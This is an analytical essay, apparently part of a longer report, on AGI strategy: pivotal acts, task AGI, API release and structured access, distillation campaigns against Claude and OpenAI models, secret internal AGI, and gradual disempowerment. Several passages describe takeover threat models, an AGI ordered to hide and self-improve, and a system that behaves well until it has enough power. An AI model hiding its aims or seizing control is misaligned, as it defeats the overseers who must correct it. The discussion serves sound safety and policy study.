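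He considered persuasion too weak, writing in a later essay that using a language model to improve public debate would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone, and no act powerful enough to do so was politically acceptable. To convey the scale, he used the example of disabling all the processors that AI runs on. He said he did not plan to do this, and that it would be easier to align an AI to carry out the act he had in mind, though that act was just as far outside what people would accept.

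MIRI (2017) had already published a longer version of this reasoning, which works backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what such a future looks like, and people who tried to decide under time pressure would probably make catastrophic mistakes. They therefore need a stable period in which to think, which requires ending the immediate danger from AGI. MIRI expected this to require new technology, and thought the most likely way to get it in time was to build an AGI that automated a small set of science and engineering tasks. The project running this AGI would need tight security, trustworthy leaders, a thorough understanding of how its system worked and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

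Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that MIRI was not trying to build AGI and that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI has since changed its strategy. It now puts policy and public communication first and argues for an international halt.

The plan depends heavily on how long the lead lasts, because the developer has to align its system, check the alignment and complete the task before others catch up. A very short lead makes that impossible, while a long one weakens the case for acting alone, because governments would also have time to respond. A commenter on Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) estimated that OpenAI was about six months ahead of the rest of the world. He expected alignment to become much easier once researchers knew what AGI looked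 like, but not easy enough to solve in that time.

### Why a single task looked easier than benevolence

*Task AGI*, a reference page on the idea, contrasts two designs. A task AGI carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A *Sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, so it would have to be value-aligned. The page gives four reasons why the task AGI might be easier to make safe:

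- It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the work.
- It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- A task has an end. Once the system has finished, it gains nothing by using more time, space or effort.
- Describing one task safely may be simpler than describing everything people value. "Cure cancer without killing the patients" is hard to specify, but a complete account of what is good is probably harder.

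According to the page, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, explained that limiting a system is hard because more power and more intelligence help with almost any task, so developers would have to prevent the system from seeking them in many different places. Withholding a particular ability may also fail, because the system can often derive it from more general ones. Another researcher doubted that the narrow task was easier, since what a given agent wants may be a fairly natural concept for a machine to learn, perhaps more natural than the many conditions that make a physical task safe.

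A task AGI also tempts its users for as long as they have it, because they can always give it another order. The builders of a Sovereign face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others. The task AGI case is the bad principal problem that Guest and colleagues describe, except that the principal may start out with good intentions and change later.

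### Ngo's alternative task

Ngo suggested the much less aggressive task of making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a more dangerous system, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If developers could make such a system safe, it would make more sense to start with another pivotal act that needed less alignment.

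Ngo expected AI to become very good at understanding the world before it became very good at seeking power. Humans evolved to survive and compete, while developers can train a system to answer questions or prove theorems. He imagined an AI that could do excellent scientific work for a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to keep going. Such a system could help with alignment without being able to carry out a long plan of its own.

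Yudkowsky answered that the same deep patterns of reasoning underlie science and power-seeking. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which gives it almost everything it needs to drive blue ones, even if it never does. He would use limits on memory as one precaution, but he didn't trust them to hold. He pointed out that an earlier language model, trained with an attention window of a few hundred tokens, had later worked with about 4,000.

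He did accept part of Ngo's case. He thought an AI might be able to prove theorems at a superhuman level without pursuing goals in the world, and if proving some theorem would save the world, he would immediately work on that instead. But he knew of no such theorem. He responded to each safer system Ngo described by asking how people could use it to stop the next developer.

Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". If catastrophe is certain unless one actor does something dramatic, gradual improvements look useless from the start. He expected early AGI to create great wealth and scientific advances, and people to take the danger more seriously as a result. Yudkowsky thought there would probably be less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and systems that could destroy the world. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the length of this interval and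 about the geopolitics. He agreed to continue within Yudkowsky's framing, so the conversation didn't settle whether the framing was right.

### How the intention itself does harm

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the plan even if nobody ever carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considered an institution that meant to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which for him included non-violent violations of other people's property. He expected the intention to damage the institution years before it had an AGI:

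- Its staff would distrust other organisations, which would then refuse to cooperate with it.
- As it grew, the staff would start to distrust one another, because any new employee who disagreed with the plan might look like a defector.
- Once it had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut it down.

Staff who moved between companies would also tell rivals about the plan. Those rivals would fear for their property and even their physical safety, which would give them a reason to race for AGI and take more risks, raising *q*. Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy, although he had met at least a dozen people who seriously did.

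Critch agreed with two of the supporters' premises: AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first developer must therefore attack the others. He argued that long before a developer has AGI, it will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He even wanted humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, and objected only to AGI developers planning to do it themselves.

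John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful in order to study them, even though people know its dangers, have seen demonstrations and have plenty of ideas for regulating it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate because its dangers are less obvious and its profits much greater. He also thought Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the chance that governments would act together. Wentworth believed that aiming to act alone made success more likely by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for rivals' reactions. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act while neglecting the effects of years of planning it.

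A small calculation shows what each of them would have to believe. Let *b* be the chance that humanity survives if no developer plans a pivotal act. Let *c* be the amount by which a developer's plan lowers that chance through fear and racing, and *p* the chance that the developer succeeds with the act. If success guarantees survival, the plan changes the chance of survival from b to

p + (1 − p)(b − c)

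This is an improvement only if p(1 − b + c) > c. If *b* is 50% and planning the act lowers it by 10 percentage points, *p* has to be above about 17%. If *b* is 5%, planning can't lower it by more than 5 points, so any *p* above 5% is enough. People who expect catastrophe by default therefore have little to lose from a desperate plan, unlike those who expect institutions to cope reasonably well. The formula also favours the plan because it counts every successful act as a good outcome, even one that leaves a dictatorship in charge.

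### A pivot without a single actor

In his second post, Critch accepted that humanity needs to change course but proposed reaching the same outcome through a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example was a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could shut down any hardware running an out-of-control AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices, installed them in their own territory and secured their own systems.

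Critch admitted that coordination would be difficult and did not predict that it would succeed. He still considered the process safer, because the world could change in stages rather than all at once. He also thought it more practical, because the institutions involved would not constantly alarm everyone else and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people willing to break into other companies.

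Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, since somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. The objection applies to the example, which does require a great deal of coercive power. But dividing that power between institutions could still make a difference, since each could refuse to take part in an abuse.

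Another critic worried that every additional committee could put careful developers further behind reckless ones. The critic pointed out that a precaution can be "safe" in the sense of causing no direct harm and still lead to more harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did much more damage than faulty tests would have. The critic also opposed making pivotal acts a taboo subject, since even somebody who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought about it carefully in advance.

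In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one supporter of gradual change compared AI to a nuclear power station, where heroic firefighters may sometimes prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop failures from spreading. A defender of pivotal acts replied that general lessons about complex systems are of little use for AGI, which has no close precedent. Raemon, who took an intermediate view, thought a set of smaller plans might be enough but that many vague plans would fail even when combined, so anyone proposing such a set should explain how it would end the danger.

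### Herd's argument that AGI spreads until somebody attacks

Critch thought developers shouldn't plan a pivotal act. Seth Herd, who expects technical alignment to be achievable, argued in 2024 that they probably won't perform one, and that this may be disastrous too. His argument has four steps:

1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders.
2. Those owners will not carry out a pivotal act.
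3. AGI that can improve itself will therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. Sooner or later, one owner will order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does this first will probably win.

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd had defended the first step. A developer who wants a system to follow instructions doesn't have to specify human values precisely, and can use the system's help to find and correct mistakes in its alignment. People in charge of AGI projects also like having power, which gives them a reason to prefer a system that follows their instructions.

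The second step depends on AI improving fairly gradually, so that an early AGI would have to rely on something like conventional sabotage followed by extensive monitoring. This might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might be too afraid to try it. Herd thought governments would be more willing to act than companies, but that the risk of escalation would also be higher. One reader expected laboratories not to try, because blocking other companies would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business.

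The third and fourth steps resemble Byrnes's argument that good AGIs may be unable to defend the world, but in Herd's version the attacker's AGI is aligned with its owner. Even a small risk from each owner adds up. Suppose every owner independently has a 2% chance per year of ordering a takeover. With three owners, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 45%, and with nine it is 84%. Herd gave no figures, so these are only illustrative. He compared the situation to nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with only nine nuclear-armed states. A reader replied that a larger number might make deterrence stronger, because an aggressor would face everyone else at once. That could help against an open attack, but much less against a surprise attack.

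A commenter found a contradiction in the argument. If the first attack wins, that attack is a pivotal act, so a pivotal act must be feasible. If stopping others from building AGI is too hard, the first attacker can't keep its victory, because somebody will build a new system and displace it. Herd agreed, but answered that a successful act could still be difficult, bloody and dangerous, that responsible owners might put it off until it became even bloodier, and that the worst owner might act before the best one.

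This answer saves the argument but changes the second step. A pivotal act now fails because decent people refuse to accept the damage, rather than because AGI is too weak. An attacker who doesn't care how many people die has more options than a developer who wants to leave the rest of the world intact, so attacks could be feasible when acceptable pivotal acts are not. The fourth step still requires the attacker to have a large advantage, and another commenter doubted that attackers would have one outside biology.

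After the discussion, Herd put his hope in a handful of governments. He thought the world could survive for a while, though not indefinitely, with a few AGIs under different governments' control. The first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI might understand the danger and agree on a global moratorium. They could share the benefits widely to win over other countries and use their AGIs to enforce the agreement with as little force as possible. Then they would use the time to solve value alignment and build a Sovereign. In Critch's terms, this is a pivotal process with very few participants. It also requires closely monitoring everybody else, and Herd said the outcome would not be nice unless the monitoring could preserve privacy.

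### How much time would it buy?

Herd's governments would need the moratorium to last until they had solved value alignment. Raemon complained that people were calling any delay of a few years or decades a pivotal act. A commenter answered that a delay could qualify if it came with a plan for using the time. Six years would be enough if somebody had a second plan that would succeed provided humanity survived for six years after AGI. Raemon said the people he had in mind had no such plan and seemed surprised to learn they needed one.

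Destroying competitors' hardware once would not delay them for long, as a reader of Critch's first post pointed out. Governments would treat the developer as an enemy and rebuild in a more hostile world, with more reason to race. To prevent this, the developer would need an AGI that could defeat every army or persuade every government, and would probably have to become a world government itself. Wentworth conceded that an act had to prevent rebuilding to count as pivotal, but thought that military superiority might not be necessary. Even if he is right, the objection weakens the case for a narrow task, because keeping the whole world from building AGI for decades is open-ended and requires constant judgements about which research to forbid and how to treat people who resist.

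The developer may also be in a hurry for reasons of its own. In a post listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, Thomas Cederborg argues that shutting down all competing projects might not gain much time because of "internal time pressure". The people in control of the only AGI may quarrel, grow old or worry that their successors will be less trustworthy, and they may want to use it against diseases that are killing people now. Removing the competition therefore gives them a stable period only if they can also govern themselves.

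### Deployment as an act of aggression

One essayist argued in 2023 that most people would, with good reason, regard the deployment of even an *aligned* AGI as a hostile act, because a powerful aligned system would spread its creators' values throughout the world without anyone else's agreement. The essayist compared this to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and correcting his eyesight by laser, which takes away his right to decide even if the operation goes well.

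The essayist then imagined a developer about to deploy the system. One by one, the world's eight billion people learn what will happen and receive a gun and permission to shoot the developer. The essayist guessed that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person. Similarly, a government that expects a rival's AGI to end its way of life could attack before the system is ready, whether or not the rival has solved alignment. If a pivotal act takes months to prepare, other states have months to strike first. The essayist concluded that developers should build specialised tools instead, and that rival powers might eventually accept a ban on AGI because nobody else could have it either.

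Some commenters rejected the word "aggression". One thought that inventing AGI was no more aggressive than inventing the aeroplane, and that responsibility lay with whoever turned it into a weapon. Another argued that aligned AGI could be purely defensive, because it might neutralise other countries' offensive weapons. The essayist answered that a nearly perfect missile shield would also end nuclear deterrence, since its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. But the essayist accepted that some pivotal acts could be fairly peaceful. For example, a system that stayed inactive unless somebody started to build a misaligned AI would interfere very little with anyone's life.

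In reply, one commenter questioned whether the first developer could impose its values at all. Google might build an AGI that did only what Google wanted, but another company could sell one that did whatever its customers wanted, and customers would prefer that one. The commenter thought it more robust to make sure somebody built the good product than to try to stop everyone from building a bad one. The essayist agreed that the danger would be less dramatic if AI improved gradually, but pointed out that human armies and companies depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, while an army of AGIs aligned with its owner can't mutiny. Another participant replied that somebody would eventually build a misaligned AGI, however good the product was.

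## Selling access to everyone: release through an API

The leading AI companies' main business is already making a good product and selling it to everyone. OpenAI started doing this in June 2020 with an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send requests to its language model GPT-3.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing GPT-3's weights. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, but smaller ones could also use an API. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access.

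At first, OpenAI admitted only a limited group of customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI was especially wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022, fits that description.

All three reasons concern OpenAI's own model. They explain why an API is a safer way to release GPT-3 than open weights, but not how selling access would protect anyone from another company's AGI.

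OpenAI had instead published its previous model, GPT-2, in stages. It later told a US agency that it had assessed the effects of each stage and released the full weights when it saw no significant misuse. It developed this gradual approach into a doctrine called *iterative deployment*, in which it releases each more capable system to the public, watches what people do with it and applies the lessons to the next one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the doctrine in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were speeding up an unsafe race.

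By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, four million developers who had built on its models, and an API that processed six billion tokens a minute. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so keeping up with that much text would take about 18 million people reading 250 words a minute without a break. Software therefore has to do nearly all the monitoring.

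### What an API controls

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed a theory of this kind of release. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into some rooms of a building but not others.

Shevlane concluded that no partial release of information permits only the good uses of a model. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. Users either couldn't get it to work or found substitute code online and could use the full model.

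*Structured access* combines two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* prevent users from retraining the model or building their own version without the restrictions. With an API, the developer can set different limits for different customers, remove a single capability that turns out to be dangerous, and let outside researchers test the model's internal workings without giving them the weights.

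Critics can object that this gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane answered that governments could set the rules for access, and doubted that open weights would spread power as widely as people assume. People who download a model can use it freely but have no say in how others use it. Many technologies also favour people who already have power. Handcuffs, for example, mostly help the police even if anyone can buy them, because the police are allowed to arrest people.

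When a developer releases an intent-aligned AGI through an API, the developer remains its principal, rather than each customer, but controls only what runs on its own servers. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models under common rules, but a reckless developer could stay out. Selling access can therefore affect other AGI projects only indirectly, through what the developer earns, what its customers do and what society learns.

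### Four routes from sales to safety

The most obvious way selling access could help is by raising money. A careful developer can spend the revenue on computing power and researchers, and so stay far enough ahead to test its systems thoroughly and do something protective before others catch up. This works only if selling access adds more to the developer's progress than to its rivals', and if the developer uses its lead to improve safety. The evidence that revenue secures a lead is weak. OpenAI had been selling access for more than four years when it conceded, in January 2025, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced its lead, as Fortune (2025) reported, though the lead might have been even smaller without the revenue.

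Customers could also use the AGI for defence, for example to repair software or screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, which would raise *s*. This assumes that defenders gain more from access than attackers do and act on what they find. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Google found security problems more effectively after adding language models to its tools for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to see where it breaks.

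However, the same essay contains evidence that defenders may be slow to adopt new models. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations making highly consequential decisions about people often still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer models are harder to test. A hospital or power company has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, and an attacker has to do neither. General availability might therefore help attackers first, even if it favours defenders once everyone has adapted.

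A third possibility is that companies that can cheaply rent an excellent AGI may not want to spend billions building their own, so *n* stays low. This depends on potential rivals wanting the work an AGI does more than they want to own one. OpenAI's argument about small companies fits that assumption, but those companies were never likely to build an AGI. The organisations that could build one often want things an API can't offer. Fortune gave the example of a financial company that doesn't want customer data to leave its own systems. A government may not want to depend on a foreign supplier that can cut it off at any time. The supplier's power to withdraw the service makes an API safer than open weights, but it also gives such customers a reason to build their own model.

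Some potential rivals can't buy API access at all. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that, for national security reasons, the company does not sell access to its model Claude in China. Chinese developers kept releasing their own models in 2026, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (Z.ai). Good APIs have not stopped people from building open models, though these still trail the best closed ones.

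Finally, gradual release might teach society how to handle AGI. People would see increasingly capable systems fail in small ways, and would improve safeguards and laws before a failure became catastrophic. This depends on dangerous failures having smaller, visible predecessors, and on people responding to them in time. Real use exposes problems that testing misses. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long.

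Sydney's behaviour was easy to notice. But if a system behaves well until it has enough power, every uneventful release would add to the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe. A year of safe use would then be much weaker evidence that an AGI is safe than that a chatbot with no reason or ability to wait is safe.

### When rivals are the customers

Competitors can use the same API as defenders and paying companies. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor that does it through the API without permission gains some of the capability that the developer meant to keep under its control. Shevlane foresaw this in 2022 and suggested request quotas.

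In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing at least seven. The following counts are Anthropic's own.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
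|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, no figure given here |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |

The table shows that quotas are difficult to enforce, because one customer can pretend to be thousands. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent almost three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The table doesn't give a growth rate, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying.

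The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch, but it is still a reason not to rely on the list for exactly which model was distilled from which.

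OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an effort to extract its models' reasoning, the working that a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but wasn't sure whether all the operators belonged to the same group, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation.

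These accounts make it likely that large-scale copying took place, but they come from the companies that lost business to it and from a government competing with China. They also don't show how much the copied data improved any particular model. In November 2026, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Copying therefore probably shortens a rival's route to AGI but leaves the rival with the rest of the work to do.

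The law does little to prevent distillation. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. A Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) thought American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to act on.

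A copied model may also be less safe than the original. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Some good behaviour could carry over, but the copier chooses which outputs to train on. Anthropic observed DeepSeek asking Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. A developer can't count on an API to spread its system's values if rivals can discard the ones they dislike.

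### Selling AI researchers by the hour

Rivals can also use the system to do their research. The US agencies reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write, analyse and improve its internal software. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture. Neither activity requires the rival to train on Claude's answers, so a defence against distillation might not stop either one.

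With an AGI, this becomes the extreme case of the relative progress problem, because any customer could hire as many AI researchers as it could afford. A developer could forbid such work but would have trouble recognising it. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with *phishing*, in which a criminal tricks somebody into revealing a password. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud, because only the attacker knows how it will be used. Similarly, a request to make a program run faster on a large cluster may come from a weather service or from a project building a misaligned AGI.

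Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new protections cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its system wrongly flagged fewer than one case in a thousand. Anthropic's claim concerns the data obtained rather than the number of exchanges, but if exchanges had fallen by the same proportion, between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million would have remained. Even the lower number is ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

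These protections weaken the argument from revenue because they require a developer to refuse paying customers. In The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic acknowledged giving up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A competitor with looser rules can take that business. The Information, a technology publication, cited anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stressed that no public technical evidence supports this, and none of the three companies had confirmed it. If the report is true, Anthropic's defences mainly shifted the copying to another developer's model.

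Commercial success also attracts competitors who copy nothing. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-known case, and a profitable AGI would send a much stronger signal to investors and governments. Release can therefore raise both *s*, the share of dangerous systems that defences stop, and *n*, the number of other projects. An API that clearly helps defenders can still make the world less safe if it brings in enough new developers. In the earlier example, with ten other projects, a 10% risk from each and a defence that stops half of the dangerous systems, the chance of avoiding catastrophe was about 60%. If selling access raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 but increases the number of projects to 15, the chance rises slightly, to 63%. With 20 projects, it falls to 54%, and the break-even point is about 17. These figures are illustrative.

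### Keeping the system secret

A developer could avoid all this by using its AGI only inside the company. Customers couldn't copy it, and competitors might not learn that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, opposes this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), but expects it to happen by default. He guesses that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He also guesses that the leaders of an AGI project will try to extend this period while the system automates their research, because they will fear public anger, faster competition and a government order to stop.

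Kokotajlo argues that in that situation, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AGI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AGI that this group believes to be aligned. Even if the AGI were aligned, the group would hold unprecedented power. Its members might start with good intentions but fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier, and ask the AGI how to avoid it.

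Kokotajlo used to think openness was more dangerous than secrecy because it would encourage a race. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects foreign intelligence services to discover a secret project anyway. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from the US Congress, but the Soviet Union found out about it.

He proposes that developers report the capabilities of their internal systems, publish their reasons for thinking these systems safe and let employees criticise those reasons in public. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored API access to every model still in internal use, without publishing the weights. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into the search for misalignment.

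A company can sell an older model to hundreds of millions of people while keeping its most capable system secret, but then the public learns about the wrong system from iterative deployment. It can also open its best system to researchers without selling it to anyone, as Kokotajlo proposes. This would give society much of the learning that Altman wanted, with far fewer opportunities for copying than general sale. Some copying would remain possible, since ten thousand researchers are hard to vet and some will work for competitors.

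One critic replied that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever chose the AGI's goals would still have the power. If the developers told the president, the president could take control of the project. If they tried to let everyone decide, no existing procedure would faithfully combine the preferences of all humanity. This objection is stronger against the hope that transparency will make AGI democratic than against the argument about alignment, since outside researchers can find a flaw in a system without having any say over its goals.

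### The case for diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Kokotajlo and favour making powerful AI widely available. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea that one system could suddenly gain overwhelming power. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into useful products, and people have to change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners reorganised the buildings and the work.

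They see a similar gap between access and use today. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The obstacles are greater in risky settings. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do only after they suspect sepsis.

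Narayanan and Kapoor think society should become more resilient instead of trying to restrict AI to a few trusted owners. They think restriction would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Restriction would also be fragile, because if thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, and if its weights leak, a society that relied on secrecy has no other protection. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and in checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. These defences would work against a human criminal and, they argue, against a misaligned AI.

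They admit their advice involves a gamble. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better technical expertise in government would help whatever AI turns out to be. Promoting competition and open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend doing these things cautiously for now and preparing to change course.

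Whether slow diffusion protects anyone from a misaligned AGI depends on how that AGI would cause harm. If it could gain power only when hospitals, banks and armies chose to rely on it, years of failed trials would give people many chances to stop it. But an AGI that breaks into computers or helps its developer build a better successor could gain power before customers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on deployment because they think most benefits and risks arise there. An AI company that uses AGI for its own research is also deploying it, and far fewer people could object to that than to the introduction of a new medical tool.

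*AI as Normal Technology* argues that deception by a system that hides its aims is an engineering problem, and that advances in AI also improve the tools for detecting it. The paper calls catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports more research, but it doesn't justify assuming in the meantime that the risk is zero. A policy that spreads AGI widely would be hard to reverse if the risk turned out to be real.

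### Losing control to systems that obey

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that widespread use could also go wrong even when every system does what its user wants. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions can neglect human interests without losing much, even though nobody has designed an AI to seize power.

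The process can reinforce itself. A company that replaces its workers with AI earns more and can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that favour further replacement. A government that collects most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue. People may also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, so the culture that shapes their political views would depend less on other people.

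A small calculation shows how this could happen without any dramatic event. Suppose companies that keep humans in charge of important decisions own 90% of the economy's capital and grow by 3% a year, while companies that leave these decisions to AI own the rest and grow by 10%. The human-run companies' share falls to 71% after 20 years and 25% after 50, even though each AI has obeyed its owners and each owner has made a decision that looked sensible at the time. The growth rates are invented, and the result depends on the gap between them lasting for decades.

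One reply is that people can remain rich and powerful without working. If they own shares in the companies that use AI, they can live on the returns and instruct their own AI to protect their interests. This resembles Christiano's argument that aligned AI lets its users acquire as much flexible influence as a misaligned rival would. But most people own little capital, and those who own some depend on courts and governments to enforce their claims. They would need political power to protect their property just as losing their jobs reduced that power.

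Another reply is that aligned AI would warn people. A citizen could ask an AGI whether a new law would weaken democracy, and millions of citizens could use AI to organise against it. This is a good reason to expect less disempowerment than with unhelpful systems, but competition would still be a problem. A company may understand that replacing its managers with AI is bad for society and still do it to avoid losing to a rival. People would have to use the advice to agree on binding rules while they still had the power to enforce them.

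Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the starting point, because they expect people and organisations to remain in control. They think a growing share of human work will be supervising AI, and that regulation and liability will keep companies from handing over important decisions too early. If they are right, the gap between the two growth rates might be small, or human-run companies might even grow faster. But they share the concern about concentrated power, inequality and democratic decline, and consider these dangers more important than a sudden AI takeover.

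An API offers little protection against this slower loss of control. Its monitors look for harmful requests, but a request to automate one department is harmless by itself. Withdrawing the system also becomes less realistic as more people depend on it, because switching off an AGI that runs payments, hospitals and public administration would itself cause a disaster. A developer could require customers to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but a customer who found this too expensive could buy from somebody else.

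## Giving defenders access first: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A developer that sells access through an API can choose who gets it first. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws they considered too dangerous for general sale. Each company gave that ability first to organisations that would use it for defence. Both companies were concerned about human attackers rather than a misaligned AGI, but the two releases are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a developer can use its lead to protect people from systems it doesn't control.

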